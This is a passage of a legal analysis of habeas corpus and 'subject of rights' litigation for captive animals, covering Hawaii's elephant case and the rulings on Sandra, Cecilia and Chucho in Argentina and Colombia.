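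The Nonhuman Rights Project complained afterwards that the judges had treated the writ as a rigid statutory remedy rather than a safeguard that courts have the authority and duty to develop. It asked the state Supreme Court to take the case in April, and the court agreed in June (Devens, McKenna and colleagues, 2026, *Order Accepting Application for Writ of Certiorari*). The organisation noted in a press release, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Case Seeking Liberty for Elephants* (2026), that Hawaii was the third state whose highest court would hear one of its elephant cases.

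The organisation has sometimes treated a court's willingness to hear a case as acceptance of its premise. In its Honolulu petition, quoted in Aloha State Daily's *Are elephants people?* (2026), it argued that New York's willingness to hear Happy's case "refuted" the notion that only humans can use the writ. The New York judges heard the case but held that only humans can. The 2015 press release similarly treated Justice Jaffe's signature as recognition of personhood.

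On 9 October 2026, Eugene Fahey, the retired New York judge who had doubted whether his court was right to turn the chimpanzees away, also filed a brief supporting the petitioner's case for the elephants. *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (Fahey, 2026) reviews the New York cases and his own opinion in them, and then argues that Hawaii should change its common law. The brief is not binding, but few people know better than Fahey exactly what the New York court decided.

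### The argument of 9 November 2026

The five-member court sat at Punahou School in Honolulu, with a trial judge filling a vacancy. The Hawaiʻi State Judiciary's *Oral Arguments Schedule* lists two questions: whether chapter 660 supersedes the common-law writ and, if not, whether that writ applies to nonhuman animals such as Mari and Vaigai.

The court can avoid ruling on elephants by answering yes to the first question, which would end the case. If it answers no, it must decide the second question, which the appeals court dealt with in a few lines. A yes to that question would not itself free the elephants. The case would presumably return to a trial judge, and the city would have to defend the confinement with evidence for the first time.

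According to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*, Davis told the justices that elephants' autonomy includes self-awareness, empathy, long memory, true teaching and theory of mind (the ability to grasp that others have thoughts of their own). He argued that they therefore have "a quality that habeas corpus protects". In evidence for the petition, William Keith Lindsay, an adviser with decades of experience in elephant conservation, had declared that the elephants can use about 1.1 acres of the exhibit, including the barn, which is far less than they need to exercise that autonomy.

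Patricia Sendao, for the city, replied that the petition was "untethered" from Hawaii's constitution, statutes and common law. She argued that the law gives certain rights to human beings and regulates animal welfare separately, and that the petitioner was using a protection for humans to bring a welfare case. Much of the evidence supports her point, since it concerns hard ground, noise and too little space, as welfare complaints usually do. But a complaint can challenge both the conditions of confinement and its legality, just as a prisoner who says his confinement is unlawful will usually also mention the size of his cell.

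Justice Sabrina McKenna worried about a slippery slope and a flood of petitions, as DiFiore had in New York. DiFiore had taken the lack of a clear limit as a reason to refuse, whereas McKenna said that if the court recognised such a right it "would have to set some sort of reasonable parameters". That may suggest she was more open to the right, but lawyers who predict votes from judges' questions are often wrong.

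Antena 3's *Elefanții Mari si Vaigai au ajuns la Curtea Supremă*, a Romanian report that draws on *The New York Times*, says she also asked whether the right would stop at mammals or extend to octopuses, reptiles and insects. The octopus is the best of these examples. Davis's list of abilities would easily rule out most insects. Octopuses solve problems and explore, but they mostly live alone and do not raise their young, so they are unlikely to show much teaching or empathy. An octopus would fail if an animal needs every ability on the list, but it may pass if self-directed behaviour is enough. The petitioner's lawyers tend to use the list when they describe elephants and the single word "autonomy" when they describe the right, and these two standards could give different answers for an octopus.

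Justice Todd Eddins, by contrast, asked whether the Great Gazoo, an intelligent alien who lands on Earth in the cartoon *The Flintstones*, could seek habeas corpus if people held him captive. This question is harder for the city than McKenna's. Gazoo can talk, argue and presumably sign his own petition, but he is not human. If he cannot have the writ, the rule depends only on species, and most people would find it hard to justify keeping him in a cage on that ground. If he can, "person" must mean something other than "human", and the city has to explain what Gazoo has that Mari lacks.

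The city can answer that Gazoo is able to follow laws and take responsibility for breaking them, so a test based on duties would allow him habeas corpus but deny it to elephants. Infants are a problem for that test, however. The city could also say that a court should not make law for aliens until one arrives. That is reasonable, but the elephants are already here in captivity.

If Hawaii's highest court ruled that the common-law writ can cover an animal, its ruling would guide every trial judge in the state, where dolphins, penguins and tigers are also held in captivity. WTOP News reported that a decision would probably apply only to the two elephants, Mari and Vaigai, but that is true only of an order to move them. As of 4 December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled.

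### What the judges left to legislators

Judges in Colorado, Pennsylvania and Hawaii all told the petitioner to take the matter to the legislature, though they did not mean quite the same thing. McGinley in Pennsylvania and the Hawaii judges were interpreting statutes, so it makes sense that they would leave any change to the word "person" to the legislators who wrote it. McGinley thought the whole subject was best left to the General Assembly. Bentley in Colorado gave the same advice after conceding that the elephants had a persuasive claim to dignified treatment, so the advice sounds more like regret than a theory of who makes the law.

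Michigan's appeals court treated the question as one of common law and said that any major change was up to the state Supreme Court. When that court declined, Welch, the only member who voted to let the courts explore the question first, observed that legislators could always reconsider the laws on confining chimpanzees. In California, according to the newspaper article, the ruling limits habeas corpus to humans.

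Wadsworth addressed the point most thoroughly. He listed Hawaii's cruelty laws to show that legislators there protect animals when they choose to. Those laws are of little use to Mari and Vaigai, since the ones he described most fully concern starving a pet or confining it cruelly in a kennel or cage. The organisation complained that sending it to the legislature was an abdication of judicial duty, and he answered that judges cannot abdicate a duty the law has not given them. That is right if chapter 660 has displaced the common-law writ, but if it has not, developing the writ is a judge's job. His answer assumes that the chapter has displaced the writ, which is the question the Supreme Court has agreed to decide.

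A legislature could act without deciding who is a person. It could forbid zoos to keep elephants, or require more acreage than Honolulu's exhibit has. Either law would probably help more elephants than a series of habeas cases, and judges would not have to decide whether habeas also covers other animals, such as octopuses. But a ban protects only the animals legislators thought to include, and it usually leaves enforcement to officials. If a zoo met every rule, still nobody would be entitled to make it justify holding an elephant.

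## Sandra and Cecilia in Argentina

Argentina's legislators have not settled what a captive ape may claim in court. The country's Civil and Commercial Code classes animals as movable things, like cars. Yet between 2014 and 2016, judges declared an orangutan called Sandra and a chimpanzee called Cecilia to be non-human subjects of rights, meaning that they hold legal rights. Both apes later moved to sanctuaries abroad. No court freed Sandra by habeas corpus, although reports commonly say one did. A judge granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, but the government that held her had already agreed to let her go.

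### One sentence in December 2014

Sandra was born in 1986 at a zoo in Rostock, East Germany, to a Sumatran and a Bornean orangutan, and came to Argentina in 1994. In November 2014 the Association of Officials and Lawyers for Animal Rights (AFADA) petitioned for habeas corpus against the Buenos Aires Zoo. AFADA's president, Pablo Buompadre, asked for Sandra's immediate release and transfer to a primate sanctuary in Sorocaba, Brazil, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, an American database of animal law. MercoPress (2014), a news agency, reported that AFADA had also filed for chimpanzees in other Argentine zoos and hoped to establish a lead case. The first judge refused Sandra's petition, and a criminal appeal court upheld the refusal on 14 November in *Orangutana, Sandra* (2014).

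AFADA went next to the Federal Chamber of Criminal Cassation, which ranks just below the Supreme Court in criminal matters. Its decision of 18 December is very short, with only one sentence of reasoning about Sandra. Judges Alejandro Slokar and Angela Ledesma relied on "a dynamic rather than a static interpretation" of the law (translation from the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Copy of Argentine Court Ruling*, 2014). They recognised Sandra as a subject of rights on the ground that animals are non-human subjects who hold rights, and said her protection was a matter for whichever court had jurisdiction. Their only authorities were two books by Eugenio Zaffaroni, a criminal-law scholar and Supreme Court judge.

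The judges did not list Sandra's rights, consider whether captivity infringed any of them, or order anyone to release or move her. Their remark about jurisdiction mattered most in practice, because it led away from habeas corpus and to the Buenos Aires city courts, where a prosecutor could investigate whether the zoo had broken the animal cruelty law.

Much of the press misreported the decision. PBS's *In landmark ruling, orangutan granted legal 'person' status in Argentina* (2014) repeated a local report that Sandra could now live in a sanctuary, and MercoPress' *Buenos Aires zoo orangutan granted writ of habeas corpus* (2014) made the mistake in its headline. Mountain (2014), in *Argentine Appeals Court Rules Orangutan Has Right to Habeas Corpus* on the Nonhuman Rights Project's website, called the decision persuasive authority for the chimpanzee cases in New York. En Segundos' *Sandra,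 la persona no humana que espera hacer historia en Argentina* (2014) was more accurate, reporting that the court had asked for a new investigation and that Sandra's lawyer, Andrés Gil Domínguez, claimed victory anyway.

Gil Domínguez also said that the court had found Sandra to be a "non-human person", but the judges had written "subject of rights". Lora (2018), in *De los sujetos no humanos hacia los animales no humanos*, complained about writers who attribute to such rulings things their sources do not contain. Calling Sandra a "person" was a smaller error than the false report that she could leave the zoo, since many Argentine lawyers treat "person" and "subject of rights" as the same concept.

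### The switch to amparo

In 2015 AFADA and Gil Domínguez, who sued as a resident of Buenos Aires, brought an amparo against the city, which owned the zoo, and the company that ran it. An amparo is a fast-track constitutional action. The claimant must identify an act or omission by an authority or a private party that injures, or is about to injure, a right in the constitution, a treaty or a statute. The act or omission must be manifestly illegal or arbitrary. Adre (2018), in *El amparo en la justicia argentina*, notes that the action does not cover physical liberty, which Argentine law leaves to habeas corpus.

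An amparo suited Sandra's case, even though the claimants complained first of all about her freedom of movement. She could not have lived free anywhere, so the realistic dispute was over where and how people should keep her. An amparo allows a judge to order a custodian to improve the conditions of captivity as well as to end it. In New York, by contrast, the judges held it against Happy that her lawyers wanted a transfer rather than a release.

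The other advantage was standing. Argentina's constitution lets affected people, the ombudsman and registered associations bring an amparo over collective rights, such as the right to a healthy environment, and the city's constitution lets any inhabitant do so. Gil Domínguez did not need to show a relationship with Sandra, as a next friend may have to in an American federal court. The judge could also hear evidence about her before deciding whether she was a person, which American courts have declined to do for any elephant.

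### Judge Liberatori's ruling

The city and the zoo company fought the case. The city argued that the claimants had no standing, that there was no real dispute for a judge to decide, that amparo was the wrong procedure and that animals cannot hold rights. It also tried to appeal several of the judge's procedural orders. Villarino (2021), a member of the judge's team, recalled in *Sandra* that the claimants had taken on representing Sandra and asked for the public guardian's office to take part because she could not exercise her rights herself. The official guardian replied that this was not his role.

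Judge Elena Liberatori spent months collecting evidence. She heard three orangutan specialists from abroad by Skype, sent court staff to inspect the enclosure and set up a panel of experts that included the veterinarian Miguel Rivolta and the biologist Héctor Ferrari. The claimants also asked her to call the cassation judges as witnesses, which suggests that the ruling of December 2014 was unclear.

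The judge decided the case on 21 October 2015, in *Asociacion de Funcionarios y Abogados por los Derechos de los Animales* (2015). She began with the cassation ruling, saw no legal obstacle to the same conclusion, and called Sandra a non-human person. Her own argument started from Law 14.346, passed in 1954, which sets a prison term of fifteen days to a year for anyone who mistreats an animal or makes it a "victim" of cruelty. She reasoned that an owner is not the victim when he is cruel to his own dog, so the law must protect the animal itself. She added that the Civil Code forbids people to exercise their rights abusively, which limits what owners may do with their animals.

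Judge Wilson later drew the same inference in Happy's case, but Liberatori did not extend it to a right to liberty. She derived from the cruelty law only a right not to suffer mistreatment or abuse, and from the expert reports a right to the best quality of life possible in Sandra's situation. She warned against giving Sandra human rights and quoted Ferrari's remark that putting clothes on a dog is also a way of mistreating it.

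Some of her supporting examples are weak evidence that animals have rights. She pointed out that Argentina's tax agency had just "retired" fourteen customs dogs with state-funded housing, food and medical care, and that a dog who comforts witnesses at a family court in Santiago, Chile, has set hours and holidays. Both arrangements are decent, but the agency could presumably end this support without any dog being able to object.

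Liberatori made three orders:

1. She recognised Sandra as a subject of rights under the cruelty law and the Civil Code's rule against abuse.
2. She told Rivolta, Ferrari and the zoo's director to write a binding report on what the city must do for Sandra.
3. She required the city to guarantee Sandra a suitable habitat and the activities needed to preserve her cognitive abilities.

None of the orders released Sandra or sent her to a sanctuary. According to Notife's *La orangutana Sandra es "sujeto de derechos"*, the Sorocaba sanctuary had offered to pay for the journey, but the city would have had to authorise it. The article also repeated the claim that the cassation court had granted habeas corpus ten months earlier.

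### What survived the appeal

Both sides appealed. The claimants wanted a transfer or, failing that, a new enclosure, and the city wanted the case dismissed. On 14 June 2016, appeal judges Díaz, Schafrik de Núñez and Juan Lima cancelled Liberatori's first two orders and kept the third (*Asociación de Funcionarios y Abogados por los Derechos de los Animales*, 2016).

The second order was easy to challenge because a judgment should tell a defendant what it has to do, and this one left the city's duties to experts who had not yet written their report. The appeal judges replaced it with an order that the city keep the enclosure suitable for an orangutan, set indicators of Sandra's welfare and emotional state, look into supervised company for her, plan her days and her diet, and measure her stress regularly by non-invasive methods.

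The appeal judges gave much less explanation for cancelling the declaration that Sandra was a subject of rights. They observed that legal scholars disagree about it and that everyone in the case accepted that the law must protect her from cruelty, whichever view was right. They did not hold that she had no rights. They didn't need the declaration to establish standing because, in their view, the right at stake belonged to the inhabitants of Buenos Aires, who have a collective interest in the proper treatment of an endangered animal in a zoo owned by their city. Villarino had described the claimants as Sandra's representatives, but on appeal they won as members of the public.

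That approach is safer for a judge, and it got Sandra an enforceable list of improvements. But the inhabitants' interests may differ from Sandra's. If most of them had preferred to keep her on display in a slightly better cage, a right that belongs to the public would have been a poor way to get her out.

The appeal judges found that no expert report recommended moving Sandra in particular to a sanctuary. Two of the foreign specialists, whose written report had accompanied the claim, urged caution, and Shawn Thompson told the court not to assume that a sanctuary was the best option. Rivolta and Ferrari said that the journey and having to form new bonds were both likely to traumatize her. They feared that other orangutans might attack her or leave her living at the edge of the group. She had been sent to a zoo in Córdoba at the end of 2007, where the staff had to separate her from the male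 she lived with. She was also strongly attached to people. The reports did not support the claimants' statement that she was lonely and depressed.

Happy's lawyers never got a hearing like Sandra's. Her case shows that such a hearing can go against the animal's supporters even when the judge is sympathetic. It also produced evidence from people who had studied Sandra herself, not all of whom worked for her custodian. The appeal judges left the city free to move Sandra later on scientific advice. In September 2016, a follow-up order, *Asociacion de Funcionarios y Abogados por los Derechos de los Animales* (2016), set up visits by Buompadre and Gil Domínguez to check compliance.

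By then the city had announced that it would close the zoo and turn the site into an ecopark. Sandra left in 2019. After a month of quarantine at a zoo in Kansas, she reached the Center for Great Apes in Wauchula, Florida, on 5 November. None of the rulings of 2014, 2015 and 2016 had ordered the move. The sanctuary's director said that Sandra was shy at first, then explored the swings and the grass. The sanctuary has an interest in reporting success, but Sandra still lives there at 40, so the experts' worst fears do not seem to have come true.

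### Cecilia's cage

AFADA filed its petition for Cecilia in 2015 in the western province of Mendoza, against the provincial zoo. Proyecto Gran Simio (2017), the Spanish branch of an apes' rights campaign called the Great Ape Project, had already been pressing the zoo over its chimpanzees. Its representative proposed sending them to the sanctuary at Sorocaba, whose director was then president of the Great Ape Project. The campaign was therefore recommending its own president's sanctuary, though that does not make Sorocaba a bad choice.

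Cecilia was about 30 years old according to Buompadre, though the judge once gave her age as 20. She had lived with two other chimpanzees, Charly and Xuxa, until Charly died in July 2014 and Xuxa in January 2015. Buompadre described her cage as small, with a concrete floor and walls and no straw or blankets, and said the temperature in it rose above 40°C in summer and fell below freezing in winter.

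The case went to Judge María Alejandra Mauricio of the Third Court of Guarantees, a criminal court. She visited the zoo unannounced in July 2015 and described the visit in *Presentación efectuada por A.F.A.D.A. respecto del chimpancé "Cecilia"* (2016). Cecilia was sitting in the only corner that got sun, and her drinking trough was empty. Someone had painted trees and bushes on the concrete. Mauricio called this a clumsy imitation of a chimpanzee's habitat, but she blamed the province's lack of money rather than the keepers.

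The province at first opposed the suit as firmly as American zoos had. Its chief lawyer, Fernando Simón, argued that habeas corpus protects only human beings, that the Civil Code classifies animals as things and that AFADA had not proved that it legally existed. He also denied that Cecilia was detained, arguing that a detention is a temporary measure ordered by an authority, whereas an 1897 law had provided for the zoo. After a hearing in September 2015, he offered to move Cecilia to Bubalcó, another Argentine zoo.

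At a later hearing, the zoo's new director and the new environment secretary's team agreed with AFADA that the Brazilian sanctuary was the best option. They told the judge that the paperwork would take three to six months, and she gave them six months. She had not yet ruled on whether habeas corpus could apply to a chimpanzee.

### A procedure written for humans

On 3 November 2016, Mauricio granted the habeas petition, declared Cecilia a non-human subject of rights and ordered her transfer to Sorocaba before autumn, which begins in March in Argentina.

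Mauricio first had to deal with the Civil Code, which classes animals as things. She thought it incoherent to do this and also punish people for mistreating animals, since those laws exist to prevent suffering and things cannot suffer. The expert reports persuaded her that chimpanzees reason, recognise themselves, grieve and have the intellect of a four-year-old child. She then drew on civil law's distinction between the capacity to hold rights and the capacity to exercise them. A newborn can hold rights but cannot exercise them, so a representative acts for it. Mauricio put great apes in the same position and suggested that an organisation, a public body or any member of the public could represent them.

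This distinction explains the rights of infants, who cannot bear legal duties either, better than any majority opinion in New York did, because under it incapacity affects only who speaks for the right holder. The distinction does not show that chimpanzees hold rights, however, and for that the judge relied on their sentience. She also compared them to deaf people who use sign language, which is a poor comparison because deaf people can exercise their own rights.

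Mauricio's account of why the detention was unlawful is thinner. Buompadre argued that no competent authority had ever ordered Cecilia's confinement. Mauricio disagreed, because the province had set up the zoo lawfully and acquired Cecilia under the laws and attitudes of the time. She then said that societies change, citing equal suffrage and same-sex marriage. But a change in attitudes does not by itself make a lawful act unlawful, and DiFiore's question about what law the zoo was breaking would have been fair here too.

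Article 43 of Argentina's constitution offered a better route, because it extends habeas corpus to an unlawful worsening of the form or conditions of a detention. Cecilia's conditions had plainly worsened when her companions died and left a very social animal alone. A judge could have ordered a remedy on that ground without condemning the founding of the zoo. Mauricio quoted the clause and described this use of the writ but did not base her decision on it.

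Mauricio said she allowed habeas corpus because neither provincial nor national law provides a specific procedure for reviewing an animal's captivity. She adapted the writ, saying its purpose was strictly to preserve Cecilia's right to live in the environment and conditions proper to her species. No such procedure existed, but less than five months earlier the appeal judges in Sandra's case had accepted an amparo for the same kind of complaint, and Mauricio did not mention their ruling.

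She also cited a Universal Declaration of Animal Rights, which gives wild animals a right to live free. She said UNESCO had drawn it up and the United Nations had approved it, and the judges in Sandra's appeal wrote much the same. Animal advocates proclaimed the declaration at UNESCO's headquarters in 1978, but neither UNESCO nor the United Nations adopted it, so it adds nothing to the legal case.

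### A healthy environment and a chimpanzee

A long part of the ruling concerns article 41 of the constitution, which gives all inhabitants the right to a healthy environment and requires the authorities to protect the natural and cultural heritage. Mauricio reasoned that Cecilia belonged to the natural heritage, because the national wildlife law covers wild animals in captivity, and to the cultural heritage, because of her relationship with the people of Mendoza. Mauricio therefore considered Cecilia's welfare a collective good, on which the community's quality of life partly depended.

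The argument made Buompadre an "affected" person who could sue in his own right, whatever the status of his association. It also meant the judge did not have to follow the exact form of the request. She relied on the Kattan case of 1983, in which two people asked a court to ban the capture of Commerson's dolphins until scientists had studied the effects. That judge thought he could not ban future conduct, but he cancelled the permits for catching fourteen dolphins, because a court may apply the right law to the facts even if the claimant has asked for the wrong thing.

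The argument from Article 41 is less convincing as an account of what people owe Cecilia. The article protects an environment fit for human development, and a chimpanzee in a cage in the Andes has little to do with any Argentine ecosystem. Mauricio acknowledged this in a way at the end of her ruling, when she asked the province's legislators to help the zoo's other exotic animals, which did not belong in Mendoza's climate. She also had to explain how sending Cecilia, as part of the community's heritage, to Brazil would preserve that heritage. She answered that a community's bond with its heritage does not depend on being near it.

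The ruling treats Cecilia both as part of "our" heritage, whose welfare the people of Mendoza have a right to, and as a subject with rights of her own. These ideas are in tension because people normally own heritage or look after it for their own benefit, which is not true of a subject of rights. Both ideas led to the same result in November 2016 because everyone wanted her to go to Sorocaba. If the people of Mendoza had wanted to keep their last chimpanzee, the judge would have had to choose between the two ideas. Liberatori had avoided this problem by treating the cruelty law as a source of Sandra's own rights, though she too cited environmental law, specifically the rights of nature in Ecuador's constitution.

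### Custodians who gave way

Cecilia arrived in Sorocaba in April 2017. Mauricio had ordered the transfer to take place "as agreed by the parties" and wrote that her decision was in line with the provincial government's own proposal. She used one of her formal orders to thank four officials by name for their cooperation, which judges seldom do for the losing side in a habeas case.

So the province could have moved Cecilia without a ruling on her legal status, and a judge could have approved the agreement without one. Declaring her a subject of rights did not resolve any remaining dispute. The province had no reason to appeal, so no higher court examined the reasoning, though a determined opponent could have challenged much of it. In Sandra's case, the city of Buenos Aires did appeal, and the equivalent declaration was not upheld.

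The lawsuit may still have helped Cecilia. When AFADA filed, the province maintained that she was a thing in a lawful cage. A few months later, after the judge's visit and a hearing, it offered to move her to another zoo, and it later accepted the sanctuary. A change of officials probably explains that acceptance better than anything the lawyers did, but the new officials took over a case in which a judge had seen the cage and three expert reports were on file, and the petition gave them a deadline.

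Sandra's custodians contested nearly everything in court, but meanwhile the zoo company rebuilt her enclosure without waiting for an order. Following the experts' first report, it added raised platforms, nests, ropes and climbing structures more than three metres high. Liberatori took this as an admission that the old enclosure had been unsuitable. The city resisted spending money on Sandra much less than it resisted the legal claim that she had rights. She left the country only after the city decided it no longer wanted a traditional zoo.

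The Bronx Zoo had also decided to give up keeping elephants eventually, but it kept Happy until she died. A zoo that is winding down may let an animal go, but only if it is willing. The Nonhuman Rights Project was asking American judges to order unwilling custodians to hand over animals, which no judge did in either Argentine case.

### The rulings as precedent

The lawyer Capacete González called the ruling in Cecilia's case historic, but it has little formal authority. Judges in civil-law countries such as Argentina work mainly from codes and statutes, and their judgments generally bind only the parties. Mauricio was a trial judge in one province, and no other court has to follow her ruling. Decisions of the national Supreme Court have much more influence, but that court does not appear to have ruled on whether an animal can hold rights.

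Judges have cited earlier rulings selectively. Liberatori treated one sentence from the cassation court as settling that animals have rights, but the appeal court set her declaration aside. Mauricio then relied on commentaries about the cassation ruling and did not mention the appeal. A judge who prefers the Civil Code's view is free to ignore all of these rulings.

AFADA and a public defender's office petitioned for habeas corpus in the province of Río Negro for a chimpanzee called Toti, citing Mauricio's ruling in Cecilia's case to show that they could sue. Toti had lived since December 2013 at Bubalcó, the zoo to which Mendoza had first offered to send Cecilia. The case later became an amparo. The company that owned the zoo objected to the procedure and the expert evidence and invoked its property rights, but the province's highest court gave priority to protecting the environment, in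 which it included the animal's life. This is the Argentine case most like the American suits, because a private owner was defending its property.

A criminal court in Buenos Aires declared a puma a subject of rights at the request of the city's environmental prosecutors. It gave permanent custody to the ecopark that replaced the zoo where Sandra had been held. The puma's new status helped the authorities move it from a private keeper to a public institution, and nobody claimed that it had a right to be free.

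Another ruling recognised Jhonny, a chimpanzee at the zoo in Luján, outside the capital, as a non-human subject of rights. In *El chimpancé Jhonny como sujeto de derecho*, González Silvano (2025), who brought the case, presents Sandra's and Cecilia's cases as the precedents that opened the way for it. She had also advised Liberatori's court in Sandra's case, so much of this line of decisions involves the same few people.

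The category still has no clear limits. Mauricio confined her declaration to great apes and denied that she was turning all animals into persons, but her argument from the cruelty law applies to every animal that the law protects. It would cover the puma and also cattle, and Argentines eat a great deal of beef. Carman and Berros (2018) observed in *Ser o no ser un simio con derechos* that one ape had become a subject of rights while the rest of the animals remained legally things. They added that Sandra had gained a kind of access to justice that many poor people in Argentina do not have.

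## Constitutional courts in Colombia, Ecuador and Pakistan

Less than nine months after a judge in Mendoza granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a judge of Colombia's Supreme Court granted it to a bear called Chucho. The order lasted three weeks. Colombia's Constitutional Court later agreed that habeas corpus was the wrong procedure for a bear, although it accepted that the constitution forbids mistreating animals. Judges in Ecuador and Pakistan went further and held that animals have rights, but the animal in Ecuador had died before anyone petitioned for her, and the claimant in Pakistan didn't use habeas corpus.

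### Three weeks of habeas corpus

Chucho is a spectacled bear, a species of the high Andes that is vulnerable to extinction. According to the Constitutional Court of Colombia's *Sentencia SU016/20* (2020), he was born in captivity at a nature reserve in southern Colombia and spent about 18 years at another reserve, Río Blanco, near Manizales. He and his sister were there to breed. In December 2016 the foundation that runs the zoo in Barranquilla, on the hot Caribbean coast, told the environmental authorities that it had room for a spectacled bear that could not return to the wild. The authorities gave the zoo Chucho, who arrived in June 2017, aged about 20.

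Luis Domingo Gómez Maldonado, a private citizen, petitioned for habeas corpus on behalf of Chucho, who had been moved from more than 2,500 square metres at the reserve to a cage of about 200. The Constitutional Court of Colombia (2019) noted that Gómez acted as an *agente oficioso*, roughly what American lawyers call a next friend. He relied on article 30 of the constitution, which allows anyone who believes they are illegally detained to seek habeas corpus personally or through someone else. A tribunal in Manizales refused the petition on the ground that animals have no fundamental rights. It said Gómez should have brought an *acción popular*, a collective action in which a judge can gather evidence and order interim protection.

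On 26 July 2017 Judge Luis Armando Tolosa Villabona, sitting alone for the Supreme Court's civil chamber, reversed that decision. He accepted that habeas corpus normally protects people's freedom of movement. But he thought it could also protect animals, as sentient beings and subjects of rights, when their basic conditions of existence were threatened. He gave the zoo, the environment ministry and three other bodies 30 days to arrange Chucho's transfer to semi-captivity, preferably at Río Blanco.

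The zoo's foundation responded with a *tutela*, the Colombian counterpart of the amparo, claiming that the ruling had violated its fundamental right to due process. Nobody doubted that a foundation could hold such a right, but whether the bear could hold any right was in dispute. The Supreme Court's labour chamber cancelled Tolosa's ruling on 16 August, and the criminal chamber agreed on 10 October. (These dates come from the Constitutional Court's formal orders. Its summary of the facts gives two earlier dates, but the labour chamber's decision (Supreme Court of Colombia, 2017) shows that 4 August was only the day it admitted the claim.) Chucho was still at the zoo when the Constitutional Court took up the case.

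### The wrong procedure

The Constitutional Court collected reports from the zoo, government bodies, universities and animal groups, and held a public hearing. Judge Diana Fajardo Rivera drafted a ruling in favour of using habeas corpus, but most of her colleagues rejected it, and Judge Luis Guillermo Guerrero Pérez wrote the judgment of 23 January 2020 instead. The vote was seven to two, according to a letter about the case from the Nonhuman Rights Project (2021) to New York's highest court. The full judgment did not appear on the Constitutional Court's website until March 2021.

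Guerrero saw the case as a dispute about Chucho's welfare, not about unlawful detention. The environmental authorities had approved the bear's stay in Barranquilla, and the bear's supporters did not want him released into the wild, because an old bear born in captivity could not survive there. Guerrero wrote that speaking of Chucho's "liberty" was only a simile that explained this dispute in human terms.

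He noted, however, that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognises a corrective form of habeas corpus, which protects the proper treatment of people in detention. Argentina's constitution also allows this form, but he said that a Colombian judge may examine only whether a detention is legal, not the detainee's living conditions. Chucho's difficulty therefore came partly from how Colombia defines habeas corpus for everyone.

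The argument about procedure is better. Any judge in Colombia can hear a habeas petition and must decide it within 36 hours. The judge may inspect the papers, question the head of the prison and interview the captive, and must order immediate release if the detention is illegal. None of this would help a judge find out whether a bear is stressed or badly fed. A judge who found the zoo unsuitable would also have to look for somewhere better and probably check on Chucho after the move. Guerrero concluded that Tolosa had used the wrong procedure from start to finish, which had deprived the zoo of a fair chance to defend itself and made a well-informed decision about the bear less likely.

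The evidence supports him on this, because no judge could have resolved the dispute over where Chucho should live in a day and a half. The zoo said that it had four vets and three biologists, that Chucho had a female bear for company, and that the warm climate, with more oxygen than the mountains, suited his age. A federation of animal groups replied that a bear from the high Andes did not belong in Barranquilla. The regional environmental authority reported that at Río Blanco he had lived behind a mesh fence with no medical history or feeding plan, so the reserve sounds less attractive than its size suggests.

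This reason for refusal is more careful than the ones New York's judges gave. It does not depend on who is a person, so it does not threaten the rights of infants or people with dementia. But it is an argument for a fuller hearing, which the Constitutional Court had just held. The court collected evidence for more than a year but did not decide whether Chucho should stay in Barranquilla. The majority observed that Colombia had no judicial procedure designed for disputes over the welfare of animals in lawful captivity, urged people to use existing procedures, and called for better ones.

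The Constitutional Court of Colombia announced in its press release, *Comunicado No. 03* (2020), that liberty is a right that cannot be attributed to animals, which made the ruling sound broader than it was. The majority limited habeas corpus to humans, but having found the procedural error, it declined to consider the zoo's separate complaint that Tolosa had treated animals as subjects of rights. The ruling therefore left open whether Chucho might have some other right.

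### What Chucho was owed

The majority explained that Colombian law already protected him in two ways. It protects wild animals as part of nature, because of their species' role in the ecosystem, and as sentient individuals with value of their own. In a 2016 decision, the court had listed what people owe to individual animals: food and water, a comfortable environment, treatment for pain and illness, freedom from fear and stress, and the chance to behave as their species naturally does. The same decision allowed the Civil Code to keep classifying animals as property.

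The last item on that list is almost exactly what Gómez wanted for Chucho. Fajardo's main complaint was that her colleagues recognised the duty, admitted that nobody had a suitable way to enforce it, and did nothing about it. She accused them of losing their way in a "labyrinth" of procedural forms. In her view, a constitutional judge who finds such a gap must adapt an existing remedy or tell the authorities to create a new one.

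She proposed treating habeas corpus "as if" it covered Chucho until legislators made something better. She described his liberty as the opportunity to live in conditions that best let him behave like a bear, and did not claim that it was the same as a human's. She also thought the speed of habeas corpus was an advantage, because animals with short lives can suffer lasting harm while a court deliberates.

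Fajardo relied on James Somerset's case and the history of habeas corpus under Latin American dictatorships as precedent. In 1993 a Peruvian student, Kenneth Anzualdo Castro, disappeared on his way home. A judge rejected his father's habeas petition for lack of proof that the officials he named were responsible, and the Inter-American Court later criticised the judge for demanding too much proof. The case shows why judges should not let procedural obstacles defeat the purpose of the writ, but it doesn't show that this purpose includes protecting bears, since nobody could seriously have doubted that a missing student had rights. Fajardo also mistakenly cited Sandra as an orangutan who had received habeas corpus in Argentina.

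Her draft would have changed less for Chucho than the dispute suggests. She wanted a technical committee to study his behaviour and advise whether he should move to a reserve or stay at the zoo, perhaps with improvements. She also wanted the environment ministry to review its conservation policy for Andean bears, because Chucho had spent his life in captivity for a breeding plan that was never viable. He might well have remained in Barranquilla, but the zoo would have had to justify keeping him to people who did not work for it.

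Five judges in the majority added separate opinions. José Fernando Reyes Cuartas accepted that animals have intrinsic value but worried that petitions for them would weaken habeas corpus as a defence against authoritarian government. That concern deserves respect in a region where people have badly needed habeas corpus, but Reyes did not explain how a ruling for a bear would make it harder for a prisoner to obtain the writ. The most likely problem is that animal petitions would take up judges' time, and a rule that puts human petitions first would mostly solve it.

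Gloria Stella Ortiz Delgado objected to calling animals subjects of rights. She argued that a subject of rights must be able to choose between courses of action, either personally or through a representative, as when parents choose a school for their child or relatives choose treatment for a patient who cannot. Allowing representatives weakens her argument, since one could also choose between a zoo and a reserve for Chucho. She replied that humans only guess at what animals want. That is a serious difficulty, but people also have to guess what newborn babies want.

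Her other objection was that if animals have a right not to suffer harm, taking the idea of a subject of rights seriously would require the state to stop them from eating one another. She thought this would wreck the ecosystems that the law is supposed to protect.

However, Ortiz was not satisfied with the existing law. She pointed out that most of it protected species, and that good arguments for conserving Andean bears did not settle what to do with this one, who could never join the wild population. She wanted legislation to specify who has authority over a captive animal's welfare and what duties a zoo has to each animal it keeps.

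### A monkey between two custodians

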